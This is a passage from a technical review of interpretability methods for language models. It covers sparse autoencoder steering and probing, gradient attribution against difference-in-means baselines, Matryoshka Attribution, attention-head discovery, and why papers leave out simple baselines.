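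The filter also changes which concepts enter the average, because every AxBench concept comes with one SAE feature and removing the feature removes the concept. Suppose an SAE scores 0.6 on 40% of the concepts and 0.1 on the rest, for an average of 0.3. A filter that keeps only that 40% doubles the average to 0.6 without improving the steering of any concept. Knowing in advance which features will work is still useful. But the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts, so for a fair comparison Arad and colleagues would have needed the score for difference-in-means on the concepts that passed the filter.

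A later test casts doubt on how well the output-score filter works in general. *From Input to Output* (2026) applied it to existing AxBench answers from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, so that only the choice of features could affect the result. The paper plotted the average steering score against the share of concepts kept and measured the area under the curve. Its own filter uses a language model to read descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature changes the output. This filter scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the output-score filter. If both percentages refer to the same area, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. However, the area covers both lenient and strict filtering, and Arad and colleagues found their largest gain with a strict filter in a larger model.

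Steering with several features at once still requires choosing the right ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), none of the selection methods gave consistently better steering as the number of features increased. Beyond a certain number, features with little or even negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Ninety more autoencoders

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that are easier to describe are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. They tested steering with the AxBench procedure, using 100 concepts per SAE.

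The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. This is the share of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. AxBench's concepts come from automatic descriptions, and a good description is apparently weak evidence that a feature can steer.

Wang and colleagues then proposed another way of choosing features. They amplify a feature and measure the change in

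C = −log p

where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If amplification lowers p from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, C rises by 0.69. They look for features that change C a lot in either direction. The average steering scores were:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
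| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the average difference in percentage points between two gains, both relative to no selection. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the gains were 146% and 75%, which differ by 71 points. Dividing one score by the other instead gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. However, selecting by output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, and in one of them the difference was large (0.389 against 0.143).

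These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so luck would have influenced the choice. They also used their own SAEs and concepts, so 0.289 isn't comparable with the 0.239 that difference-in-means scored in AxBench. Their results support the narrower claim that the choice of feature strongly affects SAE steering.

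### Better labels for the features

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum.

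In layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the SAE features from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA reference, which scored around 0.6 in AxBench. This is much better than the original AxBench result for SAEs. The method was tuned on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but it also worked on layer 17 and the remaining four. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored roughly as AxBench would predict, so the improvement doesn't come just from a different setup.

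The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen ran only SAE steering and prompting on their new concepts, and took the scores for LoRA and the other methods from AxBench. The SAEs were therefore tested on concepts such as baseball and dinosaurs, taken from the 50 best matches in each forum, while LoRA was tested on vague descriptions like the one about the condition of entities. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than in AxBench, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest may be because the labels were simpler. LoRA and difference-in-means could well have scored higher on the new concepts too.

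The experiment could easily have included difference-in-means, because the tagged posts used to match features to topics are also a contrast set from which a difference in means can be computed for every tag. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that SAEs can steer towards well-chosen concepts, but not that they do so better than difference-in-means.

Some evidence suggests that the new labels weren't the only reason for the improvement. The selected features still steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen gave them their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so matching features to human tags seems to find features that steer better. The output score contributed only modestly, and the selected features still did well without it. But Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs, so the result may depend on the model or on how its SAEs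 were trained.

They also criticise how AxBench sets steering strength and how its judge scores outputs. They write that Wu and colleagues used the same steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The critics' own choice was still probably more reliable, because it used 15 instructions at a time instead of five. Their criticism of the judge is stronger. In one example, a feature tagged "cavalry" made the model write about a horse, and the judge gave the concept a 0. Mistakes like this lower every method's scores, but they affect a comparison only if they lower some methods' scores more than others. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence of that.

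### SAE features as inputs to a probe

AxBench used one SAE feature per concept, which may be too few. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes that used up to 128 features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and the names of basketball players. For each task, they ranked the features by the absolute difference between each one's mean activations on the two classes, which is difference-in-means applied to SAE features, and trained a logistic regression on the highest-ranked ones.

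The study compared these SAE probes with five classifiers trained on the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression with and without PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. It didn't include difference-in-means, so it can show whether SAEs add anything to standard probes, but not how SAE probes compare with that simpler method.

The main test measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, first with only the ordinary probes and then with the SAE probes included. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, SAE probes had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

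Adding another method to choose from can make results worse. Suppose an ordinary probe has a true AUROC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.89. On a small validation set, the SAE probe will sometimes score higher by chance, and the researcher will then choose the worse method. If Kantamneni and colleagues had picked the winners by test score, these lucky wins would have looked like evidence for SAEs.

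They expected SAEs to help more when data are poor. SAE activations can't contain more information about a concept than the activations they come from, but the information might be easier to learn from if a few features already match the concept. To test this, they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. The SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty, although they scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks in some settings.

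SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in another language. Some of their features had picked up accidental patterns. On a task about the phrase "living room", one of the top eight features responded to materials for scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, but lowered it by 0.077 for a third. The descriptions of the SAE features made this kind of diagnosis possible, but Kantamneni and colleagues report that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at finding accidental patterns and faulty datasets.

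### Concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept most of these negative results but argue that they concern only tasks where the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect it or steer towards it, as in AxBench and the probing study. In their view, SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for.

Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses, for instance that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than using topic models, prompting a language model, or selecting from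 the original representations, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

In a second example, Lindsey and colleagues used methods closely related to SAEs to study a model that completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". A feature for rabbits was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that explanation. A researcher using difference-in-means could have tested for "rabbit" at that position, but only after guessing that the word might be represented there.

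An SAE can also be useful for discovery despite errors that would make it unreliable for detection. A feature for protests that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea that protests matter. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and check. Peng and colleagues point out that the SAE is no longer needed at that stage.

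They discuss the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts: someone who wants to make a model less sycophantic, for example, already knows what to look for. They don't claim that SAEs are useless for such tasks, and they cite Arad and colleagues as a sign that the results may improve.

Discovery doesn't necessarily require an SAE either. Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent can explain unknown activations without a learned dictionary, although it needs a large database and a capable language model. Whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery is therefore an empirical question. The headline study is stronger evidence on this than the rabbit example because it compared several methods on the same task.

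AxBench combines the two approaches. Wu and colleagues took their list of concepts from SAE features, then generated training data for about $0.008 per concept. They computed difference-in-means vectors for roughly 16,000 concepts, and at that price the data would cost about $130. They could have asked a language model to write the list instead, but it would probably have left out concepts that nobody expects to find in a network.

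## Attribution scores compared with activation differences

Gradient attribution and difference-in-means both measure how much a neuron's activation changes between two inputs. Gradient attribution then multiplies that change by how strongly the output responds to the neuron. Comparing the two methods therefore tests whether this multiplication improves the ranking of neurons. The answer depends on what the ranking is for, because a neuron's activation can closely track a concept without affecting the output that the researcher wants to explain.

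### A difference in means times a gradient

Suppose a researcher has pairs of inputs, each with one positive and one negative example. For a single pair, input times gradient gives neuron j the score

sⱼ = (hⱼ⁺ − hⱼ⁻) gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the neuron. If the output is a linear function of the layer's activation, the gradient is the same for every pair, so the average score is

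wⱼgⱼ

where wⱼ is the neuron's difference in means.

For example, suppose three neurons have differences in means of 3, 1 and 0.5, and gradients of 0, 1 and 4. Their attribution scores are 0, 1 and 2, which reverses the ranking. A researcher who wants to know where the network encodes the concept should rank neuron 1 first, because it changes most, while one who wants to know what the model uses to produce this output should rank neuron 3 first. On average, the output is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 higher on the positives than on the negatives. If neuron 3 keeps its activation and the other two get their values from the negative input, a difference of 2 remains. If only neuron 1 keeps its activation, no difference remains. Scores that include the gradient will therefore do better on a test that measures how much of the difference remains after such replacements, at least while the linear approximation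 holds.

The zero gradient of neuron 1 applies only to this output. A neuron for French might have no effect on whether the next word is "chat" or "chien" but a large effect on whether it is "chat" or "cat".

Multiplying by the gradient also solves the scale problem with ranking neurons by their raw differences. If a neuron's activation doubles and its output weights halve, its difference in means doubles but its gradient halves, so their product stays the same.

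If the output isn't linear, the gradient can vary from pair to pair. The average score is then the difference in means times the average gradient, plus the covariance between the activation change and the gradient, which can be the whole score. For example, in the indirect object identification task (IOI), a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Suppose each pair contrasts a prompt whose answer is Mary with one whose answer is someone else, and the Mary prompt comes first in half the pairs. A neuron for Mary then changes by +2 in half the pairs and by −2 in the other half, so its difference in means is zero. But the output to explain is the preference for the first prompt's answer over the second's, so the gradient changes sign too. If the corresponding gradients are +1 and −1, the score is 2 in every pair. Averaging the absolute size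 of the change would also find this neuron, without computing gradients.

AxBench used gradients to rank texts instead of neurons, so its low gradient scores say little about this comparison.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes, which can be misleading when the output levels off. Suppose the output is min(x, 1), and a neuron's activation x is 3 on the positive input and 0 on the negative one. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so input times gradient gives the neuron a score of zero. Yet changing x from 3 to 0, its value on the negative input, would lower the output from 1 to 0.

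Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient at m points on a straight path from a reference input to the real one. With the negative example as the reference input, the score is

sⱼ = (hⱼ⁺ − hⱼ⁻) × (1/m) Σᵢ gⱼ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the point a fraction i/m of the way along the path. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first third of the path and 0 on the rest, so the exact score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which equals the change in output. With five points the score is 0.6, and with ten it is 0.9. If the output is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere on the path and the average score is again wⱼgⱼ.

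The path runs between two inputs, and the activation of a neuron inside the network needn't change at a constant rate along it. A variant called conductance therefore multiplies each small change in activation by the gradient at that step. Arora and colleagues call the usual shortcut technically incorrect, but found in their work on Matryoshka Attribution that the two versions agreed closely in practice.

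Another limitation, which is harder to remove, is that a single score per neuron can't fully express how one neuron's importance depends on another's activation. Suppose the output is max(x₁, x₂) and both activations fall from 1 to 0 when replaced. Replacing either one alone leaves the output at 1, while replacing both lowers it to 0.

### How Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking

Matryoshka Attribution is a mask-learning method that learns its ranking while it replaces many components at once. Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step then works as follows:

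1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and a random pair consisting of a normal input and a counterfactual one that calls for a different answer.
2. Give each component the mask value αⱼ = σ(sⱼ + c), where σ is the sigmoid function, and choose c so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model on the normal input, but replace each component's activation with αⱼ times its usual value plus (1 − αⱼ) times its value on the counterfactual input.
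4. Measure how well the model still prefers the normal answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with k = 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with k = 2. Every component's mask value rises with the budget, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. Older mask-learning methods train for one set size at a time and add a penalty to keep the set small. Arora and colleagues also ran two of these methods at many different sizes and combined the results, which took about 50 times as much compute as training their own method once.

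Matryoshka Attribution is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start at zero, so at the first step every component has the same mask value, k/N, where k is the budget and N is the number of components. With ordinary gradient descent, the first update, averaged over random budgets, is proportional to a version of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path more than the ends, minus its mean over all components. Later updates differ because the scores determine which components the model keeps when the next gradient is computed. The method can therefore learn that a component matters only when another one is missing.

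### What the benchmark measures

Arora and colleagues tested their method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its localisation track has 12 combinations of task and model, across four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Methods rank either nodes (the attention heads, MLP blocks and input) or edges (the connections between nodes).

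To score a ranking, the benchmark keeps the top k components and gives the others their activations from the counterfactual input. It then measures D(k), the model's raw score (logit) for the right answer minus its logit for the counterfactual answer. Faithfulness is

F(k) = [D(k) − D(0)] / [D(N) − D(0)]

so it is 0 when everything is replaced and 1 when nothing is. The main metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept, at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100%.

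On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 for edges, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343%, depending on the task and model. But Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in the metric used for these scores.

Faithfulness has no upper limit. Suppose some components raise the logit difference by 6 in total and others lower it by 4, so that the whole model has a difference of 2. Keeping only the first group gives a difference of 6 and a faithfulness of 3. An average CPR of 5.6 therefore means that, averaged over set sizes, the selected components produced a logit difference more than five times as large as the whole model's. A high CPR is useful for finding components that promote an answer, but such a set doesn't behave like the model it came from.

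The metric also depends mostly on large sets. Half the area comes from sets with 50–100% of the components, and only about a tenth comes from sets with less than 10%. With a random order, faithfulness stays near 0 until half the components are present and then rises to 1. The triangle under that rise has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so a random order scores about 0.25 without identifying which components matter.

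Their replacement metric, compactness, uses accuracy instead of the size of the logit difference. Let A(k) be the share of pairs in which the right answer still has a higher logit than the counterfactual one. Compactness is the average of A(k) on a logarithmic scale of set sizes:

Σᵢ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) × ½[A(kᵢ) + A(kᵢ₊₁)] / (log kₙ − log k₁)

The score can't exceed 1, and the step from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. If the network gives the right answer only when every component is present, the ranking scores about 0.05.

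### Stronger baselines and a missing one

Instead of copying the benchmark's published results, Arora and colleagues tuned many of the baselines again. These are the averages for ranking nodes on the validation set:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
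| Node Pruning (mask learning) | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Differentiable binary masking (mask learning) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Expected gradients uses one random point on the path for each pair instead of several fixed ones.

Increasing integrated gradients from five steps to ten raised its CPR by 0.48. Matryoshka Attribution led the ten-step version by 0.76. Its lead would have been 1.24 with the five-step version as the baseline, and almost 40% of that gap would have come from the baseline's lower step count. Using 30 steps brought no further improvement.

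The ranking also depends heavily on the metric. By CPR, Matryoshka Attribution is far ahead, and on the test set it beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin. By compactness, it leads integrated gradients by only 0.01. Learning raised CPR from 1.33 to 2.06 but compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48, so it mostly strengthened the preference for the right answer rather than finding smaller sets that still produce it. Compactness misses partial effects too small to change the answer, which is a reason to keep the logit difference as well.

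For edges, compactness has even less room to improve. Integrated gradients with five steps already averaged about 0.93 out of a possible 1, so Matryoshka Attribution's large lead over it in CPR on the leaderboard (6.59 to 1.56) can't correspond to a large lead in compactness.

Matryoshka Attribution still has practical advantages. It needed 500 backward passes per task for nodes, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for integrated gradients with ten steps. Training it ten times longer raised its compactness to 0.50, and sampling small budgets more often also let it overtake integrated gradients on compactness.

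The benchmark baselines included several kinds of gradient attribution, mask learning, replacing components one at a time, and a random order. None of them ranked components by a difference in means or by the size of their activation change. So the experiment shows that some ways of using gradients work much better than others, but not how much any of them improves on using the activation change alone.

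That comparison would have taken little extra compute, because the paired inputs already provide two activations for every component. A signed difference in means could cancel out when names or numbers switch places between pairs, but the average size of the change would not. Ranking components by that average would probably place an MLP block with large outputs too high if those outputs don't affect later layers. But it would only have to beat input times gradient, whose CPR in seven of the 12 combinations was between 0.25 and 0.32, about the same as a random order's. If the gradients were close to zero because the output had levelled off, multiplying by them may have discarded useful information about the activation change.

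### Ranking attention heads by their size

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this gap by including a baseline that ranks attention heads by the size of their activations, without using gradients.

Their own method starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit. It propagates this vector backwards through linear approximations of the attention heads and MLPs to find the direction at each earlier layer that would raise the logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction for its layer. Like input times gradient, the score multiplies an activation by an estimate of its effect. It requires no counterfactual input.

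To test the rankings, Jantsch and colleagues set components to zero and measured the probability of the right answer as a percentage of its normal value. In the first test they removed the highest-ranked components, and in the second they kept only those. The score is the area under the curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first. On Known 1000, a set of factual sentences to complete, the simple ranking scored 92.77 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a random order scored 7.78. The new method scored 123.50, which is 30.73 points more than the simple ranking.

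The table shows the totals for all six models. Attribution patching is another name for input times gradient.

| Model and task | Heads by activation size | Attribution patching | Layer-wise Target Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Known 1000 | 92.77 | 81.39 | 123.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 92.92 | 84.39 | 86.87 |
| Llama-2-7B, Known 1000 | 90.24 | 120.80 | 136.45 |
| Llama-2-7B, IOI | 90.86 | 76.30 | 127.16 |
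| Qwen3-4B, Known 1000 | 71.99 | 41.98 | 104.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, IOI | 82.45 | 32.25 | 54.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Known 1000 | 70.04 | 51.69 | 187.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, IOI | 76.43 | 54.06 | 126.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Known 1000 | 90.84 | 107.72 | 143.76 |
| Mistral-7B, IOI | 94.37 | 104.50 | 172.15 |
| GPT-2 Large, Known 1000 | 60.44 | 230.65 | 191.11 |
| GPT-2 Large, IOI | 75.28 | 142.03 | 112.31 |

The simple ranking beat attribution patching in seven of the 12 rows and the new method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, in two. Without the simple ranking as a baseline, Layer-wise Target Propagation would have appeared to win every comparison except those on GPT-2 Large. The results suggest that using an inaccurate gradient can be worse than using none, though the large differences between models make it hard to tell when this happens.

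The totals are an imperfect guide to which method is better. As with CPR, scores can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose the right answer can raise its probability above normal. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, the new method raised the probability above 140% of its normal value with very few components. The probability then fell as opposing components returned, which lowered the total. A researcher who wants a small set of components that promote the answer might still prefer the new method there.

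Jantsch and colleagues also used the same default settings throughout. One of the method's settings divides the credit between two parts of each MLP. Changing it raised the IOI score in Llama-3.1-8B from about 88 to 153, well above the simple ranking's score, although a fair test would have to choose the setting on separate data.

The simple ranking may have had an advantage too. It is unclear from the paper whether the MLP neurons stayed in place when the ranking covered only heads. If they did, the simple ranking had an easier task than methods that had to rank heads and neurons together. Ranking neurons by activation size did much worse, scoring 27.21 on Known 1000 in Llama-3.1-8B.

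Activation size also differs from a difference in means, because it measures how far a head's output is from zero. A head with a large output on every prompt would rank first even if its output never changed with the fact in question. Activation size therefore suits a test that sets components to zero. For a test that replaces each activation with its value on a different prompt, the corresponding baseline would be the size of the change between prompts, which Jantsch and colleagues did not test.

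### Language neurons under two rankings

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared gradient times activation with an actual difference between groups. They audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters to check whether reported similarities between language models and brains depend on the measurement method. In one experiment, they looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English.

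The experiment ranked the MLP neurons using 32 sentences each in Chinese and English, set the highest-ranked neurons for each language to zero, and measured the increase in prediction loss on 12 other sentences per language. A model's Chinese selectivity is how much more zeroing its Chinese neurons raises the loss on Chinese than on English, and English selectivity is the same measure with the two languages swapped. When neurons were ranked by gradient times activation, Llama-3.1-8B had a Chinese selectivity of +9.8 and an English selectivity of −0.7.

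With this ranking, Chinese selectivity was significantly above zero in all 17 models, but English selectivity was in only five. Wu, Zhao and Chen then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by the difference in their activations between the two languages, taking each neuron's highest activation in a sentence. Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven of the nine. A researcher who used only the first ranking could easily conclude that these models have dedicated neurons for Chinese but not for English.

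The counts show that the asymmetry disappeared, although they describe it as a reversal. It also isn't clear how much of the change comes from the ranking, because the figure of five out of 17 includes eight models that they didn't test with activation differences. For English, a fair comparison would use both rankings on the same nine models.

The two rankings may also differ in more than the gradient. The paper defines the gradient score as the average of

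|a × ∂L/∂a|

where a is the neuron's activation and L is the prediction loss, and it doesn't mention subtracting the score for the other language. Suppose neuron P has a score of 5 on both English and Chinese text, while neuron Q has a score of 2 on English and 0 on Chinese. Ranking by the English score puts P first, and removing P hurts both languages. Ranking by the difference between languages puts Q first, and removing Q hurts only English. If the audit ranked neurons by their scores on one language, the comparison changed two things at once: whether the score included a gradient, and whether it contrasted the languages.

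General-purpose neurons may matter a great deal for English text while also supporting Chinese, which could explain why English selectivity was so often missing. Similarly, in Le and Li's experiment, the neurons that contributed most to Vietnamese were also important for English. A better test would rank neurons by the difference between their gradient scores for the two languages and compare this with their ranking by activation difference.

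Despite these problems, there is evidence of some language-specific structure. With the gradient ranking, the sum of Chinese and English selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models, so removing neurons for a language hurt performance in that language more than in the other overall. The sum can hide large differences between the languages, but it avoids requiring each language to pass its own significance test with only 12 sentences.

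### Number neurons and the shape of the selection rule

The choice of ranking can also determine what kind of neuron a researcher finds. In another experiment, Wu, Zhao and Chen gave the models the sentence "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the number. Some neurons are monotonic, so their activation keeps rising or falling as the number grows. Others have a bell-shaped response that peaks near some middle value.

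Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only monotonic ones, because linear correlation can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, a neuron whose activation is −(n − 20.5)² depends entirely on the number n, but over the numbers 1–40 its correlation with n is zero, and so is its difference in means between 1–20 and 21–40.

They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activations on held-out numbers. They now found bell-shaped neurons in every model, with hundreds to thousands among all the neurons that followed the number closely. Bell-shaped neurons made up 17–43% of the top 30 in the Llama models, but 0% in five of the seven Qwen models and at most 10% in the other two. These shares depend on the threshold used, which counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance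 than a straight line.

The audit compared the neurons' responses to "17" and "seventeen" to check whether the neurons respond to quantities or just to particular digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the curves for digits and words had average correlations of 0.59–0.70 for bell-shaped neurons and 0.30–0.51 for random neurons, so the bell-shaped neurons seem to respond partly to the quantity itself. The evidence was weaker in most Qwen models.

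Simple differences can still find bell-shaped neurons if the contrast set fits their shape. For example, comparing the numbers 15–25 with all the others would give a large difference for a neuron that peaks at 20. But the researcher would need to know roughly where the peak is, or try several ranges and test the selected neurons on new data. The experiment only records activations, so it can't show whether the models use the bell-shaped neurons, the monotonic ones or both.

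### Tracing what drives a probe

Gradient attribution can explain quantities other than the model's next-word prediction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the score of a linear probe for a concept. The paper's method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, traces which earlier parts of the network raise that score. Researchers can therefore study how the network comes to encode a concept even when the concept doesn't affect the next word. For example, a model may represent a quotation in a harassment report as toxic and still continue with the harmless word "removed".

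At the probe's own layer, attribution adds little to a difference in means. The probe's score is θ · x, where x is the activation, so its gradient is θ. If θ is the difference in means w, a neuron's average attribution is wⱼ × wⱼ = wⱼ², and ranking neurons by attribution gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their difference in means. Attribution is more useful in earlier layers, where it can help identify the components that wrote the concept into the activation.

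The choice of probe matters more when the attribution covers a single prompt. In the earlier example with two noisy neurons, w was (2, 0) and the linear discriminant was about (4.44, −3.56). Averaged over pairs, the discriminant's attributions are 2 × 4.44 ≈ 8.9 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, which only cancels noise. But for a single prompt with activations (3, 1), they are about 13.3 and −3.6, so neuron 2 is part of the explanation even though it doesn't encode the concept. With w as the probe, neuron 2's attribution would be zero. Palit and colleagues trained linear classifiers and traced individual prompts, so some of the features they found might only cancel noise.

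To make the tracing manageable, they replaced the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. These are relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to reproduce the output of MLPs, instead of an activation, from a small number of active features. For each prompt they traced the features behind the probe's score and, separately, the features behind the next word. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or those that appeared in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

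| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe's own features lowered the probe's score by about 60% but never changed the next word, while removing the next word's own features changed the word every time and barely changed the probe's score. This is a real case of the three-neuron example, where the most important components depend on the chosen output.

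Palit and colleagues conclude that separate machinery encodes the concept and generates the word, but their results support a weaker claim. They chose each group of features because tracing had linked it to one target and not the other, so the results mainly confirm that tracing predicts the effect of removing features. Removing features found in both traces also had large effects. For truthfulness, it lowered the probe's score by 93%, compared with 29% for features found only in the probe's trace. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

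A feature that doesn't affect the next word may still influence later ones. For example, a model that has detected a toxic quotation could output "removed" as the next word and still use the information about toxicity two sentences later. To test this, the researchers would need to generate longer texts after removing the features, or trace several later words.

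## Why simple baselines are left out of papers

There seems to be no published count of how often interpretability papers leave out simple baselines. The belief that they often do rests on individual cases, and other papers do include such baselines. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, included difference-in-means and even a word counter, and Jantsch and colleagues tested a ranking of attention heads by activation size. The tests of Matryoshka Attribution and the SAE probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues did not include difference-in-means, although the data to compute it were available in both.

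The closest thing to a count of missing baselines covers machine learning in general. *NIPS* (2018), a systematic review named after a leading conference, reports that almost all papers with experiments compared methods, but the vast majority had no uninformed baseline (a prediction that ignores the input). The reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had included a representative state-of-the-art baseline, so anyone counting baselines in interpretability papers would first have to decide which ones each paper needed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) argues that randomised baselines should become routine for SAEs, which suggests that they aren't yet.

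### A search for attention heads

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, propose a way to find the attention heads that carry a concept, and write that there is no directly comparable work. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), works as follows:

1. Represent the concept as a vector v. This can be the decoder vector of an SAE feature, a difference in means or, for an image label, the weights that compute the label's score.
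2. Run the model on positive examples and give each head the average cosine between v and the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
3. Keep the K heads with the highest averages. K was 3, 5 or 10 in the experiments.

To test the chosen heads, they multiply the heads' output by a number. Values above 1 strengthen the output, and negative values reverse it. In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, reversing the output of five heads chosen for French cut the share of French answers to French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE feature cut it to 3.98% at best.

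These heads clearly affect the model's choice of language, but a simpler ranking might have found heads that work just as well. The easiest comparison is with randomly chosen heads, and it matters most for the smaller effects, such as the one on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths questions. Strengthening five "reasoning" heads raised accuracy from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (11 more correct answers) and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B (31 more). Su and colleagues chose s for each model by trying several values, and they don't describe using a separate set of questions for this search. The same search with five random heads might also have gained 11 correct answers.

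Another baseline is to train a linear probe on each attention head's output and rank the heads by the probes' accuracy on held-out data. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 to choose heads for Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making a model's answers more truthful.

Difference-in-means can rank heads too. Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference in means w at a given layer is also a sum, with one term for each component up to that layer. If Δₕ is the mean output of head h on the positives minus its mean output on the negatives, the head's share of w is

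(Δₕ · w) / ‖w‖²

and the shares of all the components, including the MLPs and the token's initial vector, add up to 1.

SAMD can rank the heads differently because it ignores the negatives and the size of each head's output. Suppose v and w both point along (1, 0). Head A outputs (0.1, 0) on every text, while head B outputs (4, 3) on the positives and (0, 3) on the negatives. Head A has a cosine of 1 with v and head B has a cosine of 0.8, so SAMD ranks A first. But A contributes nothing to the difference between the groups, while B contributes 4. It would take an experiment to find out which ranking better predicts the effect of changing the heads, and Su and colleagues already had both groups of prompts for one of their concepts, safety.

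The June 2025 version of the paper includes none of these three comparators. Its appendices contain maps of the scores, the plots used to choose K, and the search for the best SAE steering strength, but no other way of choosing heads.

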